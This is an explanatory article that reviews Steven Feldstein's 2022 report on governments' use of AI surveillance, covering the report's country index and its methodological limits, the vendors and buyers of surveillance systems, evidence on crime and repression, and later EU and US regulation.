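# Steven Feldstein's report "The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance" (2022)

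## What is the report, and how does it count AI surveillance?

*The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* is a report by Steven Feldstein, Eduardo Ferreyra and Danilo Krivokapić on how governments use artificial intelligence to watch people and how democracies should respond. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a Washington foundation that makes grants to pro-democracy groups abroad, published it in June 2022 through its research arm, the International Forum for Democratic Studies. Feldstein wrote the long lead essay, Ferreyra and Krivokapić wrote short ones about campaigns in Argentina and Serbia, and Beth Kerley, a program officer at the Forum, edited the report. In the report, "AI surveillance" means government monitoring in which software classifies, matches or predicts, whether it replaces human work or does something nobody could do before.

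Before working on AI surveillance, Feldstein served under President Obama as a deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's democracy and human rights bureau. By 2019 Feldstein was teaching at Boise State University and was a fellow of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, according to Business Recorder. Feldstein now directs Carnegie's program on democracy, conflict and governance.

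Most of NED's money comes from the US Congress. Critics have long called the foundation an instrument of American foreign policy, while NED answers that it is a private body whose own board chooses its grants. The objection matters somewhat here because the report names Chinese companies as leading suppliers and urges democracies to counter Beijing. But Feldstein also criticises police in the United States, the Israeli military and Western vendors, and anyone can check the sources behind the country count.

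Feldstein argues that AI surveillance is a problem well beyond dictatorships. Police in established democracies use it too. He thinks the risks are acute in the countries in between, which he calls "swing states", where weak courts and legislatures may not stop a government from using the tools against its opponents. He argues that without rules, the technology will widen gaps in the rule of law and favour illiberal governments.

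According to the report, AI extends surveillance in three ways. It automates jobs that people used to do, such as matching a photograph against hours of footage. It classifies information and finds patterns, which helps flag anomalies or try to anticipate events. It also processes far more data than any staff could read. In an earlier paper, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Feldstein described two political consequences. Rulers who automate monitoring depend less on security forces, who might otherwise seize power. And people who can't tell whether software is monitoring their posts may censor themselves without anyone using force.

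Xinjiang, in western China, is the extreme case. Human Rights Watch documented a police platform there that collects camera footage, data intercepted from wireless networks, and scans of identity cards and licence plates from checkpoints. It also collects health, banking and legal records. Software searches this data for patterns the authorities consider threatening, and when it flags someone, security forces detain that person for questioning.

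### The four tools

Feldstein's country count covers four kinds of tool.

**Facial recognition** identifies people by comparing images of their faces with stored ones. In Malaysia, security forces worked with the Chinese company Yitu to add it to officers' body cameras, so that officers could check passers-by against a central database. Its accuracy depends heavily on conditions, and bad weather or blurry database images can cause more failures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 127 algorithms between 2014 and 2018 and found that the rate of failed database searches fell from 4.0% to 0.2%. But Feldstein also cites an independent report that put the error rate of the London police's system at 81%.

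**Safe cities** are city-wide networks of cameras and sensors that feed a police command centre. According to Huawei, its Nairobi project includes 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and a command centre supporting 195 police stations. The broader term "smart city" also covers sensors for traffic or energy use, and Feldstein intends to count such a system only if it is linked to public security.

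**Smart policing** covers data-driven methods for police response, investigation, crime prediction and sometimes sentencing. Feldstein's example in 2022 is Marseille's "Big Data of Public Tranquility" project, which was to combine predictive policing with thousands of cameras from the Chinese company ZTE. PredPol, an American predictive policing program, trains on a city's past incidents, ideally from two to five years, and updates daily. It draws red boxes as small as 500 by 500 feet on a map where it predicts crime. The training data can be biased. If police have spent years over-patrolling a minority neighbourhood, the records will show more crime there, and the software will send more patrols.

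**Social media monitoring** is software that authorities use to automatically scan large volumes of online posts. After the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, US police departments relied heavily on it, along with facial recognition, to identify suspects.

The categories overlap. The 2022 essay treats Marseille's project as predictive policing, while in 2019 Feldstein quoted local officials who promoted it as the first "safe city" in France and Europe. The same project can therefore be ticked in several columns, so adding up the columns would not give the number of systems.

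### How the index works

The count is a country-by-country index. Feldstein laid out the method in the 2019 paper and published the update as *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*.

The 2019 count started from the country list of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), a research programme at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries on democracy. The list leaves out microstates with fewer than 250,000 people. One full-time researcher and some volunteers then searched public material for each country, in English and other languages: news stories, company documents, academic articles, reports by non-governmental organisations, and expert submissions.

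The research team sorted its sources into three tiers of reliability. The first tier was major international outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*, and the second was major national media. The third was web articles, blog posts and other thinly sourced material, which the team used only when several sources agreed. The team left eight countries, including Hungary, Peru and Belarus, out of the 2019 edition because the evidence was only circumstantial or anecdotal.

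The team then recorded whether each country had documented AI surveillance and, if so, which tools and companies were involved. Feldstein decided against scoring how much surveillance each government does because he thought too little information existed and a score would mostly reflect the researcher's own bias. That seems a reasonable choice for 2019, but it means that year's table counts Malta and China as one country each, regardless of how much surveillance they do.

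The index also does not separate lawful from unlawful use. Feldstein sets out the tests international human rights law would apply: whether domestic law permits the surveillance, whether it is necessary and proportionate, and whether it serves a legitimate interest. Applying them to every country would require knowing how police forces use their systems, and governments hide much of that. A tick therefore means that a government has a tool, whether or not it has abused it.

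The 2022 edition's count excludes surveillance in private spaces such as malls and hospitals, facial recognition in personal devices, and automated border control gates at airports. The border exclusion matters because the gates are a government use of facial recognition, so a country whose only documented system is at passport control would count as having none.

The description of the 2022 data refers in one place to governments that "have acquired" these capabilities and in another to countries "actively using" them, so it is unclear which of the two the data measures. A police force can buy a system and never get it working, and Feldstein conceded in 2019 that it is nearly impossible to establish which systems are in use in any given year.

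### From 75 countries to 97

| | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with at least one tool | 75 (43%) | 97 (54%) |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Smart or safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Social media monitoring | not counted | 38 |

(The 2019 paper gives 52 countries for smart policing in its summary and 53 in a later passage.)

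The count rose by 22 governments in under three years. Some of that rise surely reflects new adoption of AI surveillance, since components got cheaper and vendors were selling aggressively. But at least three other things could also have raised the count.

The index's scope grew between 2019 and 2022 to include social media monitoring. In the 2022 essay, Feldstein writes that the 2019 index measured four types of system, including this one, but the 2019 paper lists only three. An appendix to that paper puts social media monitoring under "communications surveillance", alongside phone tapping. A country whose only documented tool was software for scanning posts would therefore have been counted only in 2022. The published totals don't show how many of the 22 added countries, if any, were added for this reason. The name also changed, from an index of AI surveillance to one of "AI and big data"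 surveillance, which leaves more room for systems whose AI content is doubtful.

Documentation also improves with time, and a more focused search can raise the count. In 2018, Freedom House, which rates political freedom, reported that 18 of the 65 countries it assessed were using Chinese AI surveillance technology. A year later, Feldstein found 47 in the same group and presented this as growth. Part of it may have been, but it is hard to believe that 29 more governments bought Chinese systems in about a year. More likely, a team looking specifically for surveillance contracts found ones that Freedom House had missed.

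The 2022 edition draws on sources going back to 2012, though most date from 2017 or later, so it may count systems that are no longer in use. If a city switched off its system in 2018 and no journalist noticed, an earlier story could still count as evidence of AI surveillance.

The facial recognition row is probably the best evidence of real spread, because that category did not obviously widen between the editions. It shows 14 more countries with documented systems, though not all of them necessarily bought those systems between the editions.

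### Do democracies adopt more?

Of the 97 countries the report identifies as having known AI surveillance capabilities, 52 are democracies. Feldstein correctly concludes that slightly more democratic governments than authoritarian ones have these capabilities. The count doesn't show which kind of government is more likely to have them, because that also depends on how many democracies and autocracies there are in total.

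V-Dem sorts countries into four types. In a closed autocracy, a person or group rules largely unconstrained by the people. An electoral autocracy has elections and other institutions that imitate democracy but fall well short of democratic standards. An electoral democracy has sufficiently free and fair elections, universal suffrage, and freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has the rule of law, respect for individual rights, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

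For 2021, the year Feldstein uses, Boese, Alizada and colleagues (2022), in *Autocratization Changing Nature?*, counted 34 liberal and 55 electoral democracies, against 60 electoral and 30 closed autocracies. The total is 179, the same as in the index. Dividing gives the adoption rates:

| | Countries in 2021 | With AI surveillance | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democracies | 89 | 52 | 58% |
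| Autocracies | 90 | 45 | 50% |

So democracies do have the higher rate, by about eight percentage points. The raw counts ranked the two groups correctly only because the groups happened to be almost the same size. If there had been 120 democracies and 59 autocracies, the same counts of 52 and 45 would have meant rates of 43% and 76%.

But reclassifying ten countries could reverse this gap. Boese and colleagues consider 20 countries too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence, and put the possible number of autocracies anywhere between 80 and 100. In a contrived case, if ten borderline democracies were really autocracies and all ten had AI surveillance, the rates would be 42 of 79 (53%) for democracies and 55 of 100 (55%) for autocracies.

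A bigger worry is that the index depends on public evidence, and democracies produce more of it. They tend to have freer newspapers, published contracts and groups that sue for documents. In 2019, Feldstein left out eight countries because he lacked verifiable evidence. Three of them, Belarus, Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan, were in the bottom tenth of V-Dem's liberal democracy ranking for 2021. The 50% for autocracies is therefore more likely to be an undercount than the 58% for democracies, and the true rates could easily be equal or reversed. The index still supports the weaker claim on which Feldstein's thesis depends, that AI surveillance is common under both kinds of government.

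Comparing the two editions also doesn't give a reliable trend by regime type, because they classify countries differently. In 2019 Feldstein reported adoption by 51% of liberal democracies, 41% of electoral democracies, 41% of electoral autocracies and 37% of closed autocracies. He sorted countries that year by averaging ratings from V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Singapore and Malaysia were electoral democracies by that measure, but the 2022 report classifies them as electoral autocracies.

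### What a trade publication found wrong

The most detailed criticism of the index came from IPVM, a video surveillance trade publication. In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, its staff reviewed the sources behind the 2019 edition and concluded that Feldstein had both undercounted and overcounted AI surveillance.

One objection to the index was that its count of 75 countries was far too low, because AI cameras were already on sale almost everywhere. The Chinese manufacturer Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its commercial range, and anyone in the United States could buy online the same facial recognition camera that the company deployed in Xinjiang. Feldstein replied that the index was about government use at scale, and not only about video. He called a thousand facial recognition cameras linked to a security operations centre "a much different story" from a few standalone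 cameras in a police department, which reveal little.

The distinction is sensible, but it isn't in the published rule. The 2019 paper sets no minimum size, so a reader can't tell how many cameras a country needs to be counted. Feldstein says there that the index does not separate governments that use AI surveillance expansively from those that use it much less. The description of the 2022 edition gives no threshold either. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, counted only "platforms" for policing and public security, which is a stricter test than whether a city has bought some Hikvision cameras, though that dataset covers only Chinese technology.

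The count included too much, because some of the evidence had nothing to do with AI. IPVM found that the evidence included case studies from 2009 and 2013 in which the Swedish company Axis supplied ordinary network cameras. For Canada, one source described sensors that detect leaking water pipes in Markham, another reported that shopping malls had tested facial recognition, and a third was a Microsoft document about AI development in Canada generally.

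Feldstein accepted much of this. He agreed that the Axis material had been included improperly, and the index was updated. The mall story was removed from the database. Markham, however, had never counted toward the index because it had only a "smart city" tag, and an item also needed a "safe city" tag to be included. Feldstein renamed the first tag "smart city (non-surveillance)" to make that clear.

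These corrections fixed particular sources, and only a new audit could show whether similar errors remain among the sources for 97 countries. The risk is highest where a country's tick rests on one or two sources. A few bad sources for a country like China or the United States would not change the headline count.

IPVM's harshest criticism was of the "key companies" column. The 2019 table listed Axis under China, where it has a negligible presence, but not Megvii, a facial recognition company that did 95% of its business there. SenseTime, then the world's most highly valued AI startup, appeared only under Mongolia. IPVM also objected to ranking companies by the number of countries in which Feldstein had found them, because Huawei and IBM document their city projects better than others do. Feldstein wanted to keep the company names but acknowledged that the report needed to be accurate about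 who supplies what. The 2022 description uses the more modest phrase "frequently mentioned companies", which fairly describes what the method can produce. The column is not a reliable measure of market share.

### Later counts

No newer edition seems to exist. In February 2026, the latest version of the dataset was still the one from June 2022, which Feldstein had last updated in March 2022. He has kept updating a different project, publishing *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* in January 2026, but it covers digital repression as a whole.

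The closest thing to a more recent count is Comparitech's *Facial recognition around the world*, a commercial website's survey of the 100 most populous countries. It graded each country from 0 (invasive use) to 5 (no evidence of use) in several settings, including policing, airports and schools. It found some government use in 83% of the countries and police access in about 75%. Feldstein found facial recognition in 78 of 179 countries (44%), but the gap between 44% and 83% doesn't measure growth. Comparitech leaves out small countries, and its "government" category includes biometric identity cards and voter registration, which are very different from street cameras. Its grades keep some of the detail that a yes/no entry loses, but they depend on the judgement that Feldstein wanted to avoid, since someone has to decide where "widespread" use ends and "invasive" use begins.

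The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* still uses the oldest figure, at least 75 countries as of 2019, and describes it as a likely lower bound, four years after Feldstein raised the count to 97. Carnegie may have contributed to this, since its map page, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, was still presenting the 2019 index of 176 countries in February 2026. The current figure is 97 of 179 countries, as of March 2022.

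## Why do governments buy these tools, and do they work?

Feldstein lists 67 swing states, the weak democracies and hybrid regimes where AI surveillance worries him most. Checks on the government are weak there, but journalists and activists still have some room to object, so public pressure might change what happens.

Feldstein has some basis for the worry. In earlier research, he found a strong relationship between restrictions on political freedom and later government abuse of surveillance technology.

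### The swing-state list

Feldstein selected countries from those that scored between 0.342 (Serbia) and 0.81 (Jamaica) on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. He excluded small island states, states with fewer than two million people, and countries that were clearly authoritarian or had recently gone through turmoil, such as Afghanistan, Haiti and Myanmar.

The published list does not quite follow this rule. It includes Montenegro, which has well under a million people, and the small island states of Jamaica and Singapore. V-Dem classified 36 of the 67 countries as electoral democracies, 29 as electoral autocracies, and two, Israel and Botswana, as liberal democracies. Those two are odd inclusions in a category defined by weak checks on government.

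These slips hardly affect the totals. Removing Montenegro, for example, would change the group's adoption rate by one percentage point at most. But the list depends on Feldstein's judgement as well as a formula, and it covers countries as different as Slovenia and Pakistan.

Of the 67 swing states, 44 have AI surveillance. Since Feldstein's index covers 179 countries and found the technology in 97, the figures for everyone else follow by subtraction:

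| | Countries | With AI surveillance | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swing states | 67 | 44 | 66% |
| All other countries | 112 | 53 | 47% |

This difference doesn't prove that swing states are especially keen on surveillance, because it could come from how Feldstein grouped the countries. He left very small and unstable countries off the swing-state list, which put them in the other group with rich democracies and closed autocracies. A tiny or war-torn state is less likely to have a camera network, and less likely to have a reporter documenting one. If 30 of the 112 countries in that group were such states and had no documented system, the rate for the rest would be 53 of 82, or 65%, almost the same as for swing states.

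Feldstein also points out that 55 of the 67 (82%) belong to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad. Membership is so common that most of the 44 adopters would be members even if joining had no effect on what they bought.

### Who sells the technology

Chinese companies lead the market. Hikvision and Dahua alone account for "nearly 40 percent" of surveillance camera sales worldwide, though that figure includes cameras that run no AI. Feldstein writes that more than eighty countries use Chinese surveillance technology. That number comes from Greitens, who counted at least 80 countries that had adopted a Chinese policing platform since 2008.

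Price is a large part of the appeal. According to *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), by the political scientists Carter and Carter, Huawei's telecommunications equipment can be up to 30% cheaper than its competitors', partly because of Chinese state subsidies and cheap loans. In 2018, the Philippines agreed to buy a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese construction company for 20.31 billion pesos, or about $400 million. A Chinese state bank was to lend 94% of the money, Greitens reports.

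China offers security ties as well as equipment. Since 2006 it has signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries, according to the University of Texas Strauss Center's June 2026 summary of Greitens's newer research. Such an agreement gives the two countries' police forces a working relationship, though it is not a purchase.

Companies from rich democracies also sell surveillance systems, including to authoritarian governments. Feldstein's best example is Saudi Arabia, which hired Huawei to build safe cities, while Google and Microsoft oversee its cloud servers. The British arms manufacturer BAE supplied mass surveillance systems, including technology for intercepting internet traffic, and Japan's NEC provides facial recognition cameras. Feldstein argues that most governments, especially wealthy ones, deliberately avoid depending on one country or supplier.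 If he is right, neither a boycott by Western companies nor a ban on Huawei would by itself leave Saudi Arabia without surveillance.

### What the buyers want

Feldstein warns that governments have their own reasons for buying surveillance tools and shouldn't be treated as passive customers of Beijing. He thinks it logical for countries such as India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya to invest in surveillance, since they variously face terrorism, insurgencies and large numbers of refugees. Some rulers also want to watch their opponents. Others may buy to keep up with rivals. Feldstein quotes the political scientist Akın Ünver, who argues that when one country gets cheap Chinese systems, its rivals may go to the same suppliers.

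Mayors, provincial governors and local heads of public safety often sign the contracts for these tools. Greitens points out that these officials answer for crime, jobs and tourism, and may need results before the next election. A closed, ready-made Chinese system is quicker to start than the open systems the United States prefers. An American warning about Beijing's strategy may therefore mean little to a mayor who has promised safer streets. Huawei seems to tailor its marketing to buyers' concerns, emphasising extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America, and data management and the environment in Europe.

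Sellers can still influence these local decisions. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, accepts in *China's Surveillance Ecosystem and the Global Spread of Its Tools* (2022) that governments buy for their own reasons, but argues that Beijing's promotion shapes what they adopt.

Greitens found evidence for both explanations. Countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, and so were countries of strategic importance to China. A country's level of democracy had little to do with whether it adopted them. But the 2020 paper does not include the statistical model, so readers cannot tell how strong these relationships are or whether they hold after adjusting for wealth and population.

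### What the trade data show

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) test this in more detail in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They checked the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's 2019 index and confirmed that 313 described an international AI deal. The rest are not necessarily errors, since a source can document surveillance without mentioning a foreign sale. They then searched the websites and press coverage of surveillance companies around the world. In all, they found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215.

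The economists compared these deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robotics and genomics, because some countries import more technology of every kind. After adjusting for economic size and the distance between trading partners, they found that autocracies and weak democracies, taken together, were about 4 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other advanced technology from a given country. For surveillance AI, there was almost no gap.

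When Beraja and colleagues write that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely" to import surveillance AI, they mean relative to those countries' imports of other technology. In absolute terms, these countries seem to buy it about as often as mature democracies with similar-sized economies. Without any adjustment, mature democracies bought more, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies.

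China's surveillance AI exports lean towards less democratic buyers. Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, they were 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, though the margin of error is wide (about 2 to 42 points). American exports showed no such lean. Some American companies refuse to sell to autocracies, but those bans seem unlikely to fully explain the difference, because the Chinese pattern was similar, though smaller, before the first ban in 2018.

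Beraja and colleagues also compared the timing of imports with unrest, which they measured by counting news reports of events such as protests, threats and violence. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. They found no such pattern in mature democracies or for imports from the United States. This supports Feldstein's point about regime incentives, since crime or traffic alone would not explain why purchases cluster in years of unrest. However, the result is only borderline significant in the simplest version of the analysis, and the measure of unrest also includes much milder events, such as expressions of disapproval.

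Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. After accounting for other characteristics of the countries, they found no difference in how likely autocracies were to receive the projects, although autocracies had seemed more likely to receive them before that adjustment.

| | What they counted | Does regime type predict purchases from China? | What else does? |
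| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greitens | Chinese policing platforms, 2008–2019 | Only weakly | High crime, strategic importance to China |
| Carter and Carter | Huawei projects, 2000–2017 | No | Large population, low income, Chinese aid |
| Beraja and colleagues | Surveillance AI deals, 2008–2021 | Yes, relative to other technology | Unrest in the same year |

These results can be reconciled. About 90% of the Huawei projects by value were in communications, a category that includes ordinary telephone and internet networks that any poor country might want. Facial recognition is more useful for controlling crowds. Most likely, Chinese companies sell to almost anyone, low prices explain much of their reach, and governments facing unrest have an additional reason to buy the surveillance products.

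### Pandemic tools

The covid pandemic gave governments another reason to monitor people. They adopted contact-tracing apps, temperature scanners and software for predicting the spread of disease. Feldstein reported in 2022 that many states had failed to introduce these tools fully or were disappointed with the results. Some vendors still benefited. Demand for temperature scanners, for example, helped Dahua expand abroad, even though the United States had sanctioned it over abuses in Xinjiang.

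Feldstein feared that pandemic monitoring would outlast the emergency. His main example was China's health code, an app that rated how likely people were to have been exposed to the virus and determined whether they could enter public places. He saw growing signs that it would stay in use and might support new forms of political repression. Greitens had similarly warned in April 2020 that tools that gained credibility in the pandemic would be hard to roll back. She noted that local police in China could see information from the new health apps almost immediately.

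Feldstein was right about repression. In June 2022, the month NED published the report, news emerged that officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou had turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them from protesting over frozen deposits. He was mostly wrong about the app's survival. In December 2022, China abandoned most of its covid controls, stopped requiring health codes in most public places and shut down its national travel-tracking app, though officials may have kept the data and experience they had gained. Feldstein's broader concern was a forecast, since he named no other country where a pandemic tool seemed likely to stay.

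### Do the systems reduce crime?

Vendors and officials promise that these tools will work. The Philippine camera deal, for example, set targets of reducing crime by 15% and improving police response times by 25%. But Feldstein suspects, citing three examples, that many systems disappoint because police lack the staff or expertise to run them, or because the parts do not work together.

The government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore, Pakistan, in 2016, and total crime in Punjab province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. This is weak evidence that the cameras failed to reduce crime, because Lahore is only one city in a province of more than 100 million people. If Lahore had a tenth of the province's crime, a 20% fall in the city would reduce the provincial total by only 2%, and a small rise elsewhere could hide it.

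The Kenyan example is a smart city that had barely begun after thirteen years of legal and logistical trouble. This was a failure of planning and construction, so it isn't evidence about whether working cameras reduce crime. The project is also separate from Huawei's system in Nairobi, which Huawei presents as a success.

For the Philippines, Feldstein relies on interviews. People there described the government's investment in Chinese surveillance as largely "security theater", meant to intimidate but with no real effect on public safety. They may well be right, but this is opinion. There was also little to measure, because the large camera project had been long delayed, partly by a campaign against it.

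Even good local crime figures would not show whether cameras work, because they don't show what would have happened without them. Cities often buy cameras because crime is rising, so a further rise may only continue the earlier trend. Cameras can also increase recorded crime by catching offences that nobody would have reported. In Kenya and Ecuador, crime might have fallen without cameras, which undermines Huawei's claims of success there. A convincing study would compare districts that received cameras early with similar districts that received them later.

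In 2022, Feldstein quoted Greitens's 2020 assessment that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China was "thin to nonexistent". The trade study and the Huawei study do not provide this evidence, because neither measures crime. In 2024, Feldstein was still asking for "realistic, empirical verification of capabilities". He told Olvera in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) that security agencies often fail to share data internally, which makes it harder to tell how well their systems perform.

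### Do they increase repression?

The evidence on repression is better, beginning with individual cases. In India, police have used facial recognition in sweeps of poor neighbourhoods where many Muslims and migrants live. In Uganda, Huawei engineers helped police intercept the messages and track the location of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opposition politician. But that operation relied on spyware and human technicians, so it does not show what AI adds.

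Carter and Carter went beyond such cases by estimating what Huawei's projects did to digital repression across many countries. For each country that received a project, they used data from countries without one to estimate how much repression there would otherwise have been. They then compared the estimate with V-Dem's expert ratings of what actually happened. These were the average changes after a project worth at least $1 million, on V-Dem's rating scale:

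| | Autocracies | Democracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet filtering | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| Social media monitoring | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Arrests for online posts | +0.21 | −0.18 |

All four increases in autocracies are statistically significant, and none of the changes in democracies are. According to the Carters, the first three increases equal about 20% to 25% of the usual gap between autocracies and democracies, and the increase in arrests equals about 10%.

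There may still be an effect in democracies, even though the finding there is "no clear effect". For social media monitoring, the only outcome here that is also in Feldstein's index of tools, the estimate for democracies is about half that for autocracies, but both estimates are too imprecise to be sure that they differ. The contrast is much clearer for shutdowns.

The study has other limits. It covers Huawei technology in general, and the Carters could not tell which projects included surveillance equipment. Experts might also have assumed that repression was rising wherever they saw a large Chinese presence. To check, the Carters tested whether Chinese aid and weapons had the same apparent effect and found that they did not. They got similar results using Freedom House's ratings.

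Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies which imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Only 1 of 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 lighter ones. The economists suggest that a government tightening control may buy cameras and weaken elections as parts of the same effort, and they do not blame the technology for the decline. Elections also seemed to deteriorate when such governments bought from the United States, although that estimate is less certain. This suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than where the system came from.

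*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis on Chinese surveillance exports and protest, argues that existing scholarship substantially overstates how much China exports repression. A student thesis deserves less weight than the two larger studies, but the disagreement shows that the question is still open.

Surveillance may also discourage protest even when it doesn't work especially well. An earlier study by Beraja and other economists found that fewer people protested in China after public security agencies bought AI software for their cameras. Olvera suggests that exaggeration could explain part of this drop, because Feldstein's interviews indicated that agencies often overstate what their systems can do. If so, the Philippine "security theater" might have discouraged protests even if it did nothing about theft.

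The most relevant result for swing states comes from a smaller analysis that Carter and Carter ran on democracies alone. Governments were less likely to use Huawei technology for digital repression where civil society was active, courts worked and the media were free. Where these checks were weak, governments were more likely to shut down the internet and monitor social media. The Carters offer this as a lead for future research, but it fits Feldstein's argument. Their example of strong checks is Costa Rica, one of the largest recipients of Huawei technology. After its president set up a unit that compiled confidential personal data, prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned and the president closed the unit.

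## What does the report ask of governments and companies, and what have they done?

Feldstein wants governments to have checks such as working courts and enforceable laws in place before they start using surveillance systems. Costa Rica already had these, so its prosecutors could raid the presidential offices. By late 2026, the European Union had turned several of his recommendations into law but postponed important parts. The United States had adopted some, then abandoned much of what it adopted.

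### Risk reports and impact assessments

Feldstein's simplest request is that agencies using AI publish regular risk reports covering privacy safeguards and any discrimination that comes from the underlying data. Because the public often learns about a surveillance system only after police have started using it, he also wants a human rights impact assessment before each sensitive use, such as flying AI-powered police drones over a protest. The assessment would examine whose rights the system could harm and how.

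In March 2024, the White House budget office ordered US federal agencies to assess any AI that could affect people's rights. The Trump administration replaced the order in April 2025 but kept impact assessments for "high-impact" systems and yearly inventories of AI uses, so this recommendation has partly survived a change of government. Under both versions, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards. Neither version covers national security systems or the state and local police who do most American policing.

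The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to what Feldstein asked for. It requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most "high-risk" AI, a category that includes much police software. This duty was supposed to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review. The earlier date applies to police systems.

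Even then, the Act might not cover Feldstein's drones. If they identified faces live, they would fall under stricter rules that already apply. If they only estimated the crowd's size and movement, the police would probably not need an assessment.

### Did Europe choose limits or bans?

Feldstein thinks ethical principles for AI are not enough, because governments and companies can endorse them without accepting any legally enforceable duty. He wants binding rules based on international human rights law. In May 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, some groups were pressing for bans on whole categories of technology, such as biometric surveillance. Feldstein thought lawmakers were more likely to choose restrictions such as court authorisation or limits on keeping data.

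The final Act contains both. These bans have applied since February 2025:

| | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live facial recognition | Police use in public places | Searches for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking; preventing terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Face scraping | Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage | Targeted collection |
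| Emotion recognition | Use in workplaces and schools | Medical and safety uses there; use by police and border agencies |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime; predictions about places |

Feldstein's forecast about live facial recognition was right. In the EU, police need a national law that permits it and, for each use, approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The forecast was a fairly safe one, because the European Commission's 2021 draft already combined a partial ban with exceptions and prior authorisation. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to remove the exceptions but gave way in negotiations with national governments.

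Feldstein was wrong about face scraping, which the American company Clearview AI used to build its facial recognition database. The ban on crime prediction doesn't cover PredPol, which forecasts where crime will happen. So Europe mainly limited the tools that police want most rather than banning them, as Feldstein expected.

Some of those limits are weak. The Act does not apply to national security, and it classes matching faces in recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning it, so the authorisation rules for that use do not apply until December 2027. This distinction has already mattered in Hungary, one of Feldstein's swing states, which in March 2025 banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the Act, but a government can answer that checking photographs after a march is not "live" use.

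The Act also does not stop European companies from exporting systems they could not sell at home. This is a serious gap given the report's focus on swing states, most of which are outside the EU.

Feldstein had hopes for the Council of Europe too, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and three countries on the swing-state list (Israel, Georgia and Moldova). The treaty commits governments that ratify it to assess the risks of AI and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But they do not have to apply it to national security, and they can choose how to apply it to private companies, which leaves out a lot of surveillance.

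### American rules and the data brokers

In 2022, Feldstein pointed to the White House's planned "AI bill of rights" as a promising start. After public listening sessions, the White House published it that October as a set of nonbinding principles. President Biden then issued an executive order on AI in 2023 and a memorandum on AI in national security in 2024.

President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025 and rescinded the memorandum on June 5, 2026. Its replacement requires AI to be used consistently with civil liberties but gives no details, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The administration promised a framework of safeguards for September 2026.

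Feldstein also asked for limits on what governments can get from data brokers, which collect and sell personal data. He named LexisNexis, Nielsen and Acxiom as brokers that openly sell data on millions of people for police surveillance software. He proposed a privacy law that would define what brokers may collect and give people a way to hold them accountable.

Congress has not passed one. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make phone companies hand over a week of someone's location history, and in June 2026 it extended this reasoning to shorter periods. Federal agencies argue that these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to produce data, so they buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. The US Special Operations Command, for example, bought access to location data collected from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million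 downloads. A bill to close this loophole passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never took it up.

The loophole matters more now than it did in 2022. Older police software mostly linked records that shared a name or telephone number. As Just Security explains, a large language model can also read unsorted text and infer a person's political views from it. An analyst could ask the model which people in a purchased dataset are likely to join a protest.

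### Oversight and public involvement

Feldstein recommends national oversight bodies, such as task forces that keep reviewing how AI affects privacy and human rights. He wants outside experts and civil society groups to help write the rules as equal partners, because agencies often ask for comments only when a project is nearly finished. He thinks citizens need to be able to judge what an algorithm does to people, but don't need to understand how it works.

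The AI Act gives this some legal force. Member states must have an independent authority, usually the data protection regulator, supervise high-risk police AI. But the supervisors are officials, and civil society does not have an equal role. Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes since 2023, but these mostly test advanced models and do not review police cameras.

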